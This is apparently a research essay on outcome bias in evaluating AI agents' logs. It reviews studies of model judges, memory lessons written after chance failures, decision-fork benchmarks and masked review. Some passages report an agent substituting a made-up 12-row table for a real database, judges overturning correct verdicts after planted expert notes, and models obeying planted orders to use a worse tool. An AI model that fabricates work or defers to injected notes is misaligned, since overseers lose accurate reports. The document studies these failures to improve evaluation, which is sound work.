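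For relating behavior to outcomes, the paper advises evaluators to first count how often a behavior occurs in successful and in failed runs, and to avoid claims about causes unless they have an experiment or something close to one. This advice would have exposed the gap in the later study, whose five failed runs allow neither that comparison nor causal claims. The advice does not include hiding the outcome from the people who label the behavior, and without that precaution the counts can mislead.

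Suppose agents stop exploring early in half of failed runs and half of successful runs. Readers who know the outcomes search the failed runs harder, and notice 80% of the early stops there but only 40% in the successful runs. They will record early stopping in 40% of failures and 20% of successes, and conclude that it is twice as common in failed runs. These numbers are invented, but the difference in detection is about as large as in the trial with the fabricated manuscript.

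### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have given human experts the same research agent's log with different outcomes and compared their ratings. The nearest equivalent, *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), concerns a model judge. In one case, the judge examined a database and found strong evidence that an agent had completed its task. It still answered that the agent had failed, because an added note attributed that verdict to an expert. The judge was deciding whether the run had succeeded, not whether the agent had made good decisions.

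Researchers could create suitable logs without inventing much. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment where agents gathered information about medical cases and then made a diagnosis. The researchers kept the gathered information fixed and had each model repeat only the final diagnosis, 2,000 times in total. Most runs led consistently to a right or a wrong answer, but some led to both. Each of those mixed runs provides two real logs that are identical until the final diagnosis, which is right in one and wrong in the other.

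It is harder to get a different outcome by rerunning the final step of a research project, because a tuning experiment usually gives much the same result each time. Experimenters could instead write a plausible alternative ending, as Caplan and colleagues did with their anesthesia cases. The released Personas log would be a good place to start. Three groups of machine-learning researchers could read its first five hours. Experimenters would tell one group that experts had rejected the paper, tell another that experts had accepted it, and tell the third nothing about the decision. Each group would then judge whether the agent had stopped exploring too early.

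The third group's answers would show how strongly the log alone supports the verdict, and would supply the starting probability for estimating the warranted outcome effect. The participants couldn't already have heard how the project ended, and such people will become harder to find as more researchers read about the study.

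## Tests on language models that judge runs or learn from them

Language models read many logs before any person does. According to *Grounded but Not Immune*, agents now produce too many logs for people to grade by hand, and the logs are often too long and technical. Developers therefore ask a model judge to rate the runs or pick out the ones an expert should read, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they searched an airline benchmark for flawed tasks. If outcomes bias the model judge, the expert may inherit that bias through its ratings or its choice of runs.

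Models are also easier to test than people, who may remember their first rating of a case and repeat it. A model starts a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give the same judge the same log with two different endings, thousands of times if necessary.

### Hindsight in legal and medical judgments

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites two studies that tested models for hindsight effects. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on how knowing an outcome affects judgments of legal responsibility, and found much larger effects in models than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' clinical judgments shifted when the models could see a patient's complete timeline.

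The legal study is close to a log review because both involve judging what someone should have foreseen. A model judge with a strong hindsight effect could blame the invented agent for tuning that brought no gain more harshly than a human expert would. However, the 2024 models are now several generations old.

Newer models are less prone to some biases, but not all. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had models choose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% and 21% of the verdicts of two models from 2024, beyond the changes expected by chance, but at most 6% for five models from 2026. But the newer models reacted as strongly as the older ones to an emotional tone. The 2024 hindsight result is therefore a reason to test current models, but it doesn't reliably predict what those tests would find.

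The clinical study is relevant to how much of a log a model judge should see, because a full log, like a complete patient timeline, mixes what was known at the time with what happened later. But some of the shift in that study may have been warranted, since later symptoms can be evidence of what was wrong with the patient all along.

### A right answer reached by bad reasoning

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe a bias they call fallacy oversight, in which a model judge ignores reasoning errors because the final answer is correct. The equivalent in a log review would be approving a badly reasoned decision because the run succeeded.

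To test for it, they took pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other. A model then rewrote the clearer answer so that its reasoning made no sense but its conclusion stayed the same. This made the other answer the better one, so a judge that read the reasoning should have switched to it.

Lukassen and colleagues repeated this test in October 2026 with 500 pairs, mainly to study typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A typical 2026 model judge that writes out its verdict costs 37 times as much, so developers may be tempted to use the cheaper kind to screen large numbers of logs. The eight typed decision models tested clearly responded to the reasoning. For the median model, breaking the rewritten answer's reasoning lowered the probability of preferring that answer by 0.83 on average.

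However, the errors were easy to spot. One rewritten answer calculated the price of a pen using unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The invented agent concluded from one tiny test that sorting texts "has no effect", a mistake that is much easier to miss.

Both answers in each pair were also correct, so the judge couldn't choose between them by outcome. Even a judge that gave most weight to final answers could have used the reasoning to break the tie. A stricter test of outcome bias would pair a badly reasoned right answer with a well-reasoned wrong one. The models' good performance here doesn't show how they would judge such a pair.

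The same study also found that the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. This result may matter more for logs, because an agent's notes may sound different when its experiments are failing, and a model judge could react to that even if it never saw the final result. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone might not explain the whole drop.

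### Lessons from failures that happened by chance

Some agents read their own logs, write down lessons after each run, and consult those lessons before the next one. A single unlucky result could therefore have a lasting effect on how an agent behaves. For example, an agent whose tuning failed by chance might record that tuning is a waste of time.

Nakayashiki tested whether this happens, using 256 invented situations. In each one, an agent had a regular task, such as sending invoices, and could use either of two tools. A record of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. The tools cost the same, so choosing the more reliable one was the right decision.

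A model read a scripted account of a previous run in which an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, then either succeeded or met a temporary error. Nakayashiki assigned these outcomes, so they showed nothing about how good the choice was. The model then wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures.

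Next, a fresh session of the same model had to say which tool it would use first in the next run. It saw both tools' records, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. The note was either the lesson from that run, a lesson written after the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed the design and analysis in advance and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

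One more failure by the better tool should hardly have mattered. In a sample situation, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8%.

After a chance failure of the better tool, models given the lesson written from that failure still chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. The rate was 0.4% both for models given the irrelevant fact and for models given a lesson written from a success. Models that read the failure lesson after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the lesson had almost no effect on its own. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

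In one case, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other backup tool if the first one fails. This is sensible advice within a single run, but in the next session the agent applied it at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool, even though it could read in the record that failures were independent. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and that the agent should keep using the more reliable tool.

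Lucky successes did no comparable harm. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the model has to think about why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, which presupposes that something needs to change. The scripts could also have contributed, because in them the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

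If the instructions caused the error, anyone who asks a model judge to explain a failed run, as *Demystifying Agent Skills* did, risks repeating it.

### When one failure might mean another

In half of the situations, the record stated that failures were independent, one-off events. There, the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 points in the other half. (These figures subtract the effect of the irrelevant fact and any difference that also appeared after successes.)

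The smaller figure is the better estimate of clear error. If failures are independent, a failure in the last run is no reason to switch to a worse tool. Without a statement of independence in the record, a model might reasonably have wondered whether the better tool was still broken. In the sample situation, switching would make sense if the chance that it was still broken was above about 28%, assuming that a broken tool always fails and the other tool is unaffected.

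But a real worry of this kind should also have led models to switch without the lesson, and they almost never did. The lesson contained no new evidence, since the model already had the record and the result of the previous run. However, the prompt said only that the notes came from earlier runs, so a model could have treated them as reflecting wider experience. The evidence therefore gave little reason for the extra switching, even in the ambiguous half, but relying on the notes was not wholly unreasonable.

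### Differences between models and two partial remedies

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other used the same wording after successes and failures, and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

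| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with three added sentences | Lesson from a single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
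| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Few of the models were close to the average. Three never chose the worse tool, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in almost two in five cases. Each model read only its own lessons, so a high rate could mean that it wrote bad advice or that it followed advice too literally.

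Kimi K3 ignored every bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed only 4 of 1,024, but failure lessons still affected both models. A developer who tested them only with planted orders would have missed this problem.

The three added sentences, which are close to what a careful organizer might tell a human reviewer, lowered the average only to 7.5%. Fischhoff's students also made almost no allowance for what they knew when he asked them to disregard it. The single instruction lowered the average further, to 3.1%, but it differed from the standard instructions in two ways and barely helped Mistral Large 4.

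Both remedies might also remove warranted outcome effects along with the bias, which the experiment was not designed to detect. None of its failures was a sign that a tool had become less reliable, so a model that learned to write "nothing needs to change" after every failure would do well in this test but badly when a tool actually broke.

No model in the experiment rated a decision, so the 11.6% measures how often a written lesson led to a worse choice. It doesn't settle how a model judge would score the original choice. A model might rate the choice of the better tool fairly and still write a lesson that misleads its next session. The study is also new, nobody has replicated it, and only language models have reviewed it so far.

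The materials would suit a direct test of ratings, though, because the quality of every decision is known and the outcomes are arbitrary. Researchers could give a model judge the same scripts and ask it to rate the agent's choice from 0 to 10. In the situations with independent failures, any consistent gap between the ratings for successes and failures would be outcome bias.

### An expert's verdict in the prompt

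A model judge's input can also include someone else's note about how a run ended. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, four model judges decided whether agents had completed coding, database, file and web-search tasks. The judges had the full logs and tools for inspecting the finished work. Automatic checks determined the correct verdicts.

Each judge assessed a run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a note claiming that an expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the log overturned about one in ten.

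The judges often had the right evidence when they changed their verdicts. Other models compared the judges' work with and without the note. They found that in 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge had investigated properly and reached the correct conclusion before deferring to the expert. These two judges also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations. Difficult runs may have caused both, but simply telling a judge to look harder is unlikely to solve the problem.

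In other cases, the judge stopped investigating sooner because of the note. One agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, noticed the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that an expert had found the work complete, it made 11 calls, treated the made-up data as a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete. The reviewers who found fewer planted errors in a manuscript with a positive result may similarly have checked less carefully.

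Some deference was reasonable, because an expert's confident verdict is normally evidence. The notes always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so they were true whenever that verdict was wrong. False notes led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to abandon 18% of its correct verdicts, but true notes also led it to correct 30% of its wrong ones. The bias is clearest where the judge had already verified the answer, for instance by counting all 200 rows that an agent had moved to a database.

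The most effective remedy was one line in the prompt telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This reduced harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it might work less well against hints they hadn't anticipated.

The main experiment asked only whether runs had succeeded, and a reported outcome is direct evidence of that, so the results are only an indirect guide to ratings of decisions. Still, a judge that abandons its own count of database rows might easily abandon its view of a decision, which no query can confirm. Verdicts tended to be more stable on tasks with runnable tests than on tasks that were harder to check, although the researchers did not measure how checkable each task was. If that pattern holds,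 ratings of decisions would be among the easiest to sway.

### Whether an auditor's flags follow failure

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) checked whether information about failures had misled the model they used as an auditor, Claude Opus 4.7. The model looked for defects in benchmark tasks, such as a requirement that the grader enforces but the instructions never mention. In one mode, it read only the task and its grading materials. In the other, it also read the test results and logs of agents attempting the task.

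The model flagged more tasks as having major defects when it had the logs than when it didn't, on nearly all of the eight benchmarks where the researchers compared the two. The logs may reveal real problems that the task description doesn't show. Alternatively, seeing an agent fail may have biased the model toward blaming the task.

Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation by sorting the tasks according to whether the agent had passed. On most of the benchmarks, the extra flags were not concentrated among failed tasks, as they should have been if the model was only flagging failures. The model with the logs also flagged a substantial share of the tasks that agents had passed, sometimes a larger share than the model without the logs did.

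This rules out the extreme possibility that the flags just repeat the score. It doesn't rule out a weaker bias, in which the model finds defects in both groups but searches more thoroughly after a failure. A higher rate of flags among failed tasks wouldn't have proved bias either, because agents are more likely to fail defective tasks.

Human reviewers fully confirmed 23 of a sample of 25 major defects that the model had flagged on one coding benchmark with the help of logs, so it rarely flagged false defects there. But checking only flagged defects can't show how many the model missed in tasks that agents passed, and it would miss more of them if it searched those tasks less thoroughly than failed ones.

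The flags concerned faults in tasks, not agents' decisions, so the audit provides little evidence about outcome bias in ratings. A team whose model judge flags poor decisions could easily reuse the audit's check by counting the flags in successful and failed runs. Running the judge again on the same logs with the test results removed would be more informative. An expert could then examine the flags that appeared only when the logs showed a failure, and decide whether the failure had exposed a real mistake or only made an ordinary decision look bad.

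## Cutting the log at the decision point

The log has to be cut right at the decision, so that the reader sees nothing that came after it. In *Divergent Paths*, a small model that had seen a few finished runs of a task could often predict, long before a new run ended, whether it would succeed. A human reader might pick up similar clues from a log that continued past the decision.

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published Taste-Bench, which tests language models with questions built from truncated logs. Two people also worked through 100 of the candidate questions.

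### Finding forks in finished runs

Each question is about a decision fork, a point where an agent could have taken either of two options and the records show how both turned out. A single run usually shows only the option the agent took, so Pan and colleagues looked for forks in two other places.

One way to find a fork is to compare parallel runs, in which agents attempt the same task separately. If two attempts proceed in much the same way until they diverge, and one succeeds while the other fails, the point of divergence is the fork. The successful attempt's direction becomes the label, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct.

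The other is a detour within one run, where an agent takes one direction, hits an error or a failing test, and then completes the task another way. The fork is the step just before the agent took the direction it later abandoned, and the label is the direction that worked.

In one pair of parallel runs, the agents had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding, the table of numbers that represents words and parts of words. The corruption had raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 2.55 to 10.5. One agent retrained only the table and brought the loss down to 7.38. The other kept multiplying the table by different constants and got no lower than 10.15, so retraining is labeled the better choice.

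The tested model reads only the task, the log up to the fork and a short, neutral description of each direction. It answers every question twice, with the directions in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times, because swapping the order changes many models' answers. Guessing at random each time would score 25%.

The logs in a parallel pair come from two separate attempts, so they match less closely than the two versions of the invented log, which are identical up to the choice. The tested model reads the log of the attempt that succeeded, and that attempt may have succeeded partly because of better work before the fork. The log could also hint at what the agent was about to do, although in the two parallel examples printed in the paper, the agent's last notes lean towards the losing direction.

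### From 4,657 candidates to 502 questions

Pan and colleagues started with 2,677 runs by software-engineering agents and 1,132 runs on AI research tasks, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had released. GPT-5.6 Sol read the runs with their outcomes, proposed forks and rejected most of them. Its instructions were to reject a fork if the difference in outcome came mostly from luck, a crash or a typing error, or if the better direction was obvious only in hindsight. Four other models then judged and filtered the rest.

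| Stage | Forks left |
|---|---|
| Candidate forks from both sets of runs | 4,657 |
| After GPT-5.6 Sol applied its instructions | 1,809 |
| After removing forks that all four judges got right from the two descriptions alone | 729 |
| After removing forks where any judge, having read the full record, disagreed with the label | 502 |

The final set has 390 engineering questions and 112 research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models tested, averaging 59.7% across the two fields, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the questions, which may have helped it. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the research questions, with 64.3%.

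More reasoning made no difference. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting changed its accuracy by −0.2 percentage points.

### The same readers before and after the outcome

To check the labels, Pan and colleagues gave two reviewers 100 questions, 70 from the final set and 30 that the filters had removed. For each question, a reviewer first said which direction she would choose at the fork, or that she was unsure. She then saw summaries of what had happened in both directions and said which decision had been better, that neither was clearly better, or that the choice didn't explain the difference in outcome.

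The change between the two answers would be the closest existing measurement of how knowing the outcome affects people who read agents' logs, but the paper reports only the second answers. Of those 200 answers, 172 named one direction as better, and 170 of those matched the label.

The reviewers' agreement with the labels is weak evidence that the labels identify good decisions. Each label is the direction with the better outcome, and the reviewers had just read the outcomes. A reviewer could therefore match the label by recognizing the better decision or, through outcome bias, by favoring the direction that had succeeded.

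The reviewers named neither direction in 28 answers, which suggests that they did more than pick the winner. But 15 of the 100 questions were forks that the filters had removed because the judges didn't all support the label, and the reviewers may have declined to choose mainly on those.

Even with the first choices, the size of the bias would be hard to determine, because a choice between two directions doesn't show how confident the reviewer is. Suppose she finds a fork too close to call, then learns that one direction succeeded and the other failed. This result might justify only 69% confidence that the successful direction was the better choice. She should still name that direction at every such fork, so her second answers would match every label even if she had no bias. To measure outcome bias, the researchers would need her to give a probability or a rating both before and after she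 learns the outcome.

### How outcomes still determine the right answer

Truncation hides the outcome from the reader, but the outcome still determines the label. Suppose a second agent reached the same point as the invented one and used its last 20 GPU-hours to test sorted texts on a larger model. If only tuning or only testing sorted texts brought a gain, the successful choice would be the label, even though the reader would see the same question in either case.

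The figure of 69% comes from a simple calculation. Suppose one direction succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the benchmark keeps only pairs with opposite outcomes. The better direction succeeds and the worse one fails with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The reverse happens with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The label therefore names the better direction with probability

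$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.69.$$

A reader with perfect judgement would score 69% on such forks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.7% would be fairly close to the maximum. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the label would be right 99% of the time and 59.7% would look poor. Nobody has measured the probabilities for the real forks.

The filters should remove some lucky results, but they are better at confirming what happened than at establishing which choice was wiser. In the last filter, the judges saw which attempt had passed and were asked which direction produced the better outcome. They still refused to confirm at least one doubtful label. In that case, an agent had to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. A combination of attacks had worked on 80% of its sample, while a one-pixel attack had worked on 43%. The combination later ran out of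 time at full scale, so the label favored the one-pixel attack. The judges disagreed, which removed the fork.

The filter for trivial questions could make the problem worse. It discards a fork when all four judges pick the winning direction from the descriptions alone, so it keeps a fork where the direction they all picked lost through bad luck. If the judges always recognized the better direction in the 0.6 and 0.4 example, the filter would keep only the forks with the wrong label. That is an extreme case, and GPT-5.6 Sol's instruction to reject lucky results works against it.

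Identifying detours depends on hindsight in another way. GPT-5.6 Sol had already read the whole run when it decided whether a competent engineer could have proposed the successful direction before seeing the first one fail. Fischhoff's students did badly at a similar task.

A detour can also be a sensible choice. One agent was looking for the formula behind a column of numbers. It had found most of the formula, and the remainder fell steadily as a variable, X3, rose. The agent first tried a straight line, which missed by up to 0.54. It then tried the other permitted functions and found that the cosine of X3 fitted almost perfectly. The benchmark counts the straight line as the wrong choice, although testing it took little effort. A sharp reader might have guessed the cosine because the remainder ranged from 0.541 to 1, close to the cosines of 1 and 0.

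Pan and colleagues have evidence that the labels reflect more than luck. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, 41 engineering tasks from which they had taken forks. It completed 14.6% of them without advice and 39.0% when advised to take the labelled direction at each fork. If the labels had been mostly accidents of single runs, following them in new runs should have helped much less. But the advice also included a firm instruction to run tests before submitting, and the paper doesn't describe a group that received only this instruction. The tasks were also all in engineering, so the result doesn't show how reliable the research labels are.

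### Forks that only later work could settle

Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the questions by how far past the decision point a reader would have to read before the label was clearly justified.

| What would justify the label | Engineering questions | Research questions | Average accuracy of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the log | 141 | 17 | 62.3% |
| Hints already in the log | 173 | 46 | 42.9% |
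| The first observation after the fork | 40 | 16 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or more later work | 36 | 33 | 21.0% |

Cutting the log loses more for research than for engineering. Later work was necessary to justify the label in 29% of research questions and 9% of engineering questions. A reviewer of a truncated research log will therefore often lack the evidence that eventually showed which option was better.

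The true share may be higher still, because GPT-5.5 had the right answer when it sorted the questions, and a fact can seem decisive once its outcome is known. It placed 377 of the 502 questions in the first two rows, where the log alone should be enough. The models averaged 42.9% in the second row, which suggests that some of the hints were harder to use than its sorting implied.

The results in the last row are worse than guessing would explain. A model that guessed but kept its choice when the order changed would be right in both orders about half the time, not 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15 of these 69 questions right in both orders, and its answer changed with the order on only 54 of all 502 questions. Unless most of those 54 were in this row, it chose the losing direction in both orders more often than the winning one.

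At these forks, the direction that won often looked worse at the time. Experts might have seen something the models missed. Or the losing direction may have been the better bet, and the fork may have stayed in the benchmark because its result was surprising. The human reviewers' first choices would help decide between these explanations, since their 70 questions from the final set covered all four rows.

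A reviewer can judge whether the agent chose sensibly at such a fork even if no one could have predicted at the time which direction would win. In the invented log, she can see that the agent treated one tiny test as conclusive. She can also conclude that both options were defensible, an answer Taste-Bench doesn't allow because it tells models that exactly one direction is better.

Cutting the log at the decision point also removes what the expert could legitimately have learned from the outcome. By the Bayesian formula, she would learn most from it when she is still unsure after reading the log. Several other designs are meant to keep that information without having her judge a decision by the one result that happened to follow it.

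### Restarting from the same point

Restarting the agent at the fork many times, equally often in each direction, and counting the successes would be more reliable than comparing a single pair of runs. If the success probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the better direction would have more successes in 86% of the cases where the counts differ with ten restarts in each direction, and in 98% with fifty. In the invented example, each restart would use 20 GPU-hours, so ten in each direction would use 400 GPU-hours to assess a decision about 20 GPU-hours.

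In *Divergent Paths*, models attempted customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks 50 times each. The experiments used only tasks that had produced both successes and failures in ten trial attempts. On these tasks, the same starting conditions led to both outcomes. But each repeat began at the start of the task, so the results don't show how much any one decision contributed.

Restarts remove only the luck that varies between them. If sorting texts helps larger models, it will probably help in all ten restarts, and if tuning is useless for this model, it will probably fail in all ten. The better direction would then be clear, but the agent couldn't have known it when it chose. A fair assessment has to average over everything that might have been true given the log, including the possibility that sorted texts do nothing. That would take many similar projects, because the facts about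 sorted texts stay the same each time one project is restarted.

### Running the options that agents ranked last

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested even the options that an agent would normally have dropped. Six models, working either alone or as a team, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. Each agent set a passing threshold for each experiment's result. Before any experiment ran, the agent also stated the probability of passing and ranked the five by how worth pursuing they were. Separate models then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

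Hindsight could not affect forecasts and rankings that the agents had already submitted. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a miss as 0, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecaster who always gave the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240.

A new session of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, made forecasts about as accurate as those of the agent that wrote the plans. This is mildly encouraging for truncation, because it suggests that a reader with a clear written plan may judge its chance of success as well as the agent could.

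To score the agents' rankings, three model auditors judged each experiment's value with hindsight, after seeing the results. They valued the agent's first choice most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the auditors ranked sound experiments higher if the result had passed the threshold, despite instructions not to. The agents also tended to favor experiments that were likely to pass. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so a bias among the auditors towards passes would have made the agents' rankings look better.

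Kanke attributes the auditors' preference mostly to clearer evidence. In a review added after the study, the same three models found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed, and informative in only half of those that missed. This difference supports a warranted outcome effect but doesn't rule out bias, because the models also knew the results during the review.

Whether an experiment passed also depended on where the agent had set the threshold. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth had required 8 and failed. An expert who marked down the fourth agent's decision because its experiment "failed" would be penalizing the agent for setting a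 stricter threshold.

The study also includes a measure of obviousness that the results could not have influenced. Models that had read only the original paper each listed ten experiments they would run next, and 44% of the agents' proposals matched an experiment on the lists. The reviewers answered a similar question after reading the results, and were told to answer as they would have before the run. Experts reviewing a log could likewise list the options they would consider at the decision point before reading which one the agent chose.

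### Averaging over many runs

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged models by their results but averaged those results over many runs. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. This setup separates decisions from their execution, which a log reviewer has to do mentally.

The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, and each model attempted a task six times with up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU. At least two human experts also attempted each task. Claude Opus 5.5's main score was 2.3, meaning that the best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, even though the model completed six runs on each of seven tasks (it refused the eighth). Most of the uncertainty came from differences between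 tasks. One run on one task is therefore very weak evidence of how well an agent makes decisions.

Comparing a model's average with the best human attempt also favors the humans, because the best of several attempts is partly the luckiest.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this luck by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random starting points. They estimated that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average result would miss a single result by about a fifth of the typical change between one experiment and the next. This is a minimum because it leaves out differences in how the second model might have written the code. The tasks also had unusually quick and reliable scoring, so results in open-ended research are probably noisier.

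The score covers a model's decisions as a whole, so the logs were more useful for seeing which ones were good. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A reviewer can check a truncated log for the experts' habit, and would find that the invented agent lacked it.

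### Changing decisions at random

The last design intervenes in decisions while the agent is working. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents that proposed actions such as canceling an order. Each proposed action was randomly assigned, with equal probability, either to go ahead immediately or to be reviewed first by a second model. The second model could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

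Because chance alone determined which actions the second model reviewed, the two groups should not otherwise differ on average. Let $h$ be the log so far, $A$ be 1 if there was a review and 0 if there wasn't, and $Y$ be the final outcome. The effect of a review at that point is

$$b(h) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, A = 0],$$

with later reviews still left to chance. One run contains many such coin tosses, so it contributes evidence about many decisions. In practice, no two logs are alike, and Sawarni and colleagues average the effect over groups of similar decisions.

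Analyzing actions in small groups can reveal problems that are hard to see in larger groups. In simulated phone-assistant tasks, reviewing all actions that involved times and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For actions that converted a date and time into a timestamp, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of actions and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

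None of these tasks involved research, but the design could help test whether agents commit to an approach too early, a question that Kirgis and colleagues' five failed runs left open. Whenever an agent was about to drop a hypothesis after one small test, a coin toss could determine whether it first had to run a larger one. Averaged over many projects, the difference in results would show whether dropping hypotheses so quickly is usually a mistake. That average would cover both true and false hypotheses, which restarts of a single project can't do.

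The main obstacle is cost. One of the customer-service experiments used 2,280 runs. Each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents could spend $3,000 on model calls, so running the same number of research projects could cost nearly $7 million, excluding GPUs. A smaller experiment might be enough if the effect were large.

The result would also apply to a type of decision, not to any particular one. Even if larger tests help on average, an agent with only 20 GPU-hours left could be right to skip one. But a reviewer reading a log cut at that decision could start from measured odds instead of having to estimate them herself.

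## Hiding the outcome from the reviewer

Masking keeps more of the log than truncation does, because it removes only the final outcome. Journals have tried something similar by sending reviewers a paper without its results.

### Peer review without results

In 2015, *Comparative Political Studies* invited manuscripts for a special issue whose reviewers would not see the results. Authors could submit a plan for a study they hadn't carried out, or a finished paper with the results and discussion removed. The guest editors didn't see the results either until they had made their decisions. They describe the pilot in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016).

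The editors received 19 submissions. One author withdrew, and the editors rejected eight papers without review and eventually accepted three of the remaining ten. Of the reviewers invited, 37% declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%. The reviewers wrote more than usual about the theory and whether the design tested it, and the journal's regular editors agreed that the reviews were better than average. In Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?* (2016), Findley reported that one of the three accepted studies found null results and another found partly null results.

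Findley and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, because the same papers never went through ordinary review. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in something new, which may have made them more careful.

Some reviewers were frustrated because they considered the direction and size of the results a core part of a paper's contribution. A few admitted that they usually relied on strong findings to decide. One referee, Matt Winters, told the political science blog The Monkey Cage that papers are more pleasant to read when the authors have results to trumpet. Reviewers also struggled to say which studies would be worth publishing with a null result, which can mean that the theory is wrong or that the test was too weak.

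This last difficulty matters less in a log review, where nobody has to decide whether a finding deserves space in a journal. "What would we learn if this found nothing?" is a good question to ask about an agent's plan. In the invented agent's small test of sorted texts, we would have learned almost nothing from a null result, because the test used only one tiny model.

The journal's regular editors were less enthusiastic than the guest editors. They told The Monkey Cage that some reviewers had refused to believe the papers were results-free, and they objected that reviewers had no data to question. They did not expect to repeat the experiment. But the *Journal of Development Economics* made its version permanent after just over a year, according to a World Bank blog post. In computing, *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends masked review for research on search and recommendation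 systems, and *Position* (2024) suggests a two-phase review for machine learning, with results added in the second phase.

A randomized trial would be more informative than these pilots. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* and a plan to follow it with such a trial. The journal closed the pilot in 2020 and no longer offers masked review. The journals' experience therefore shows that masking is workable, but not how much bias it removes.

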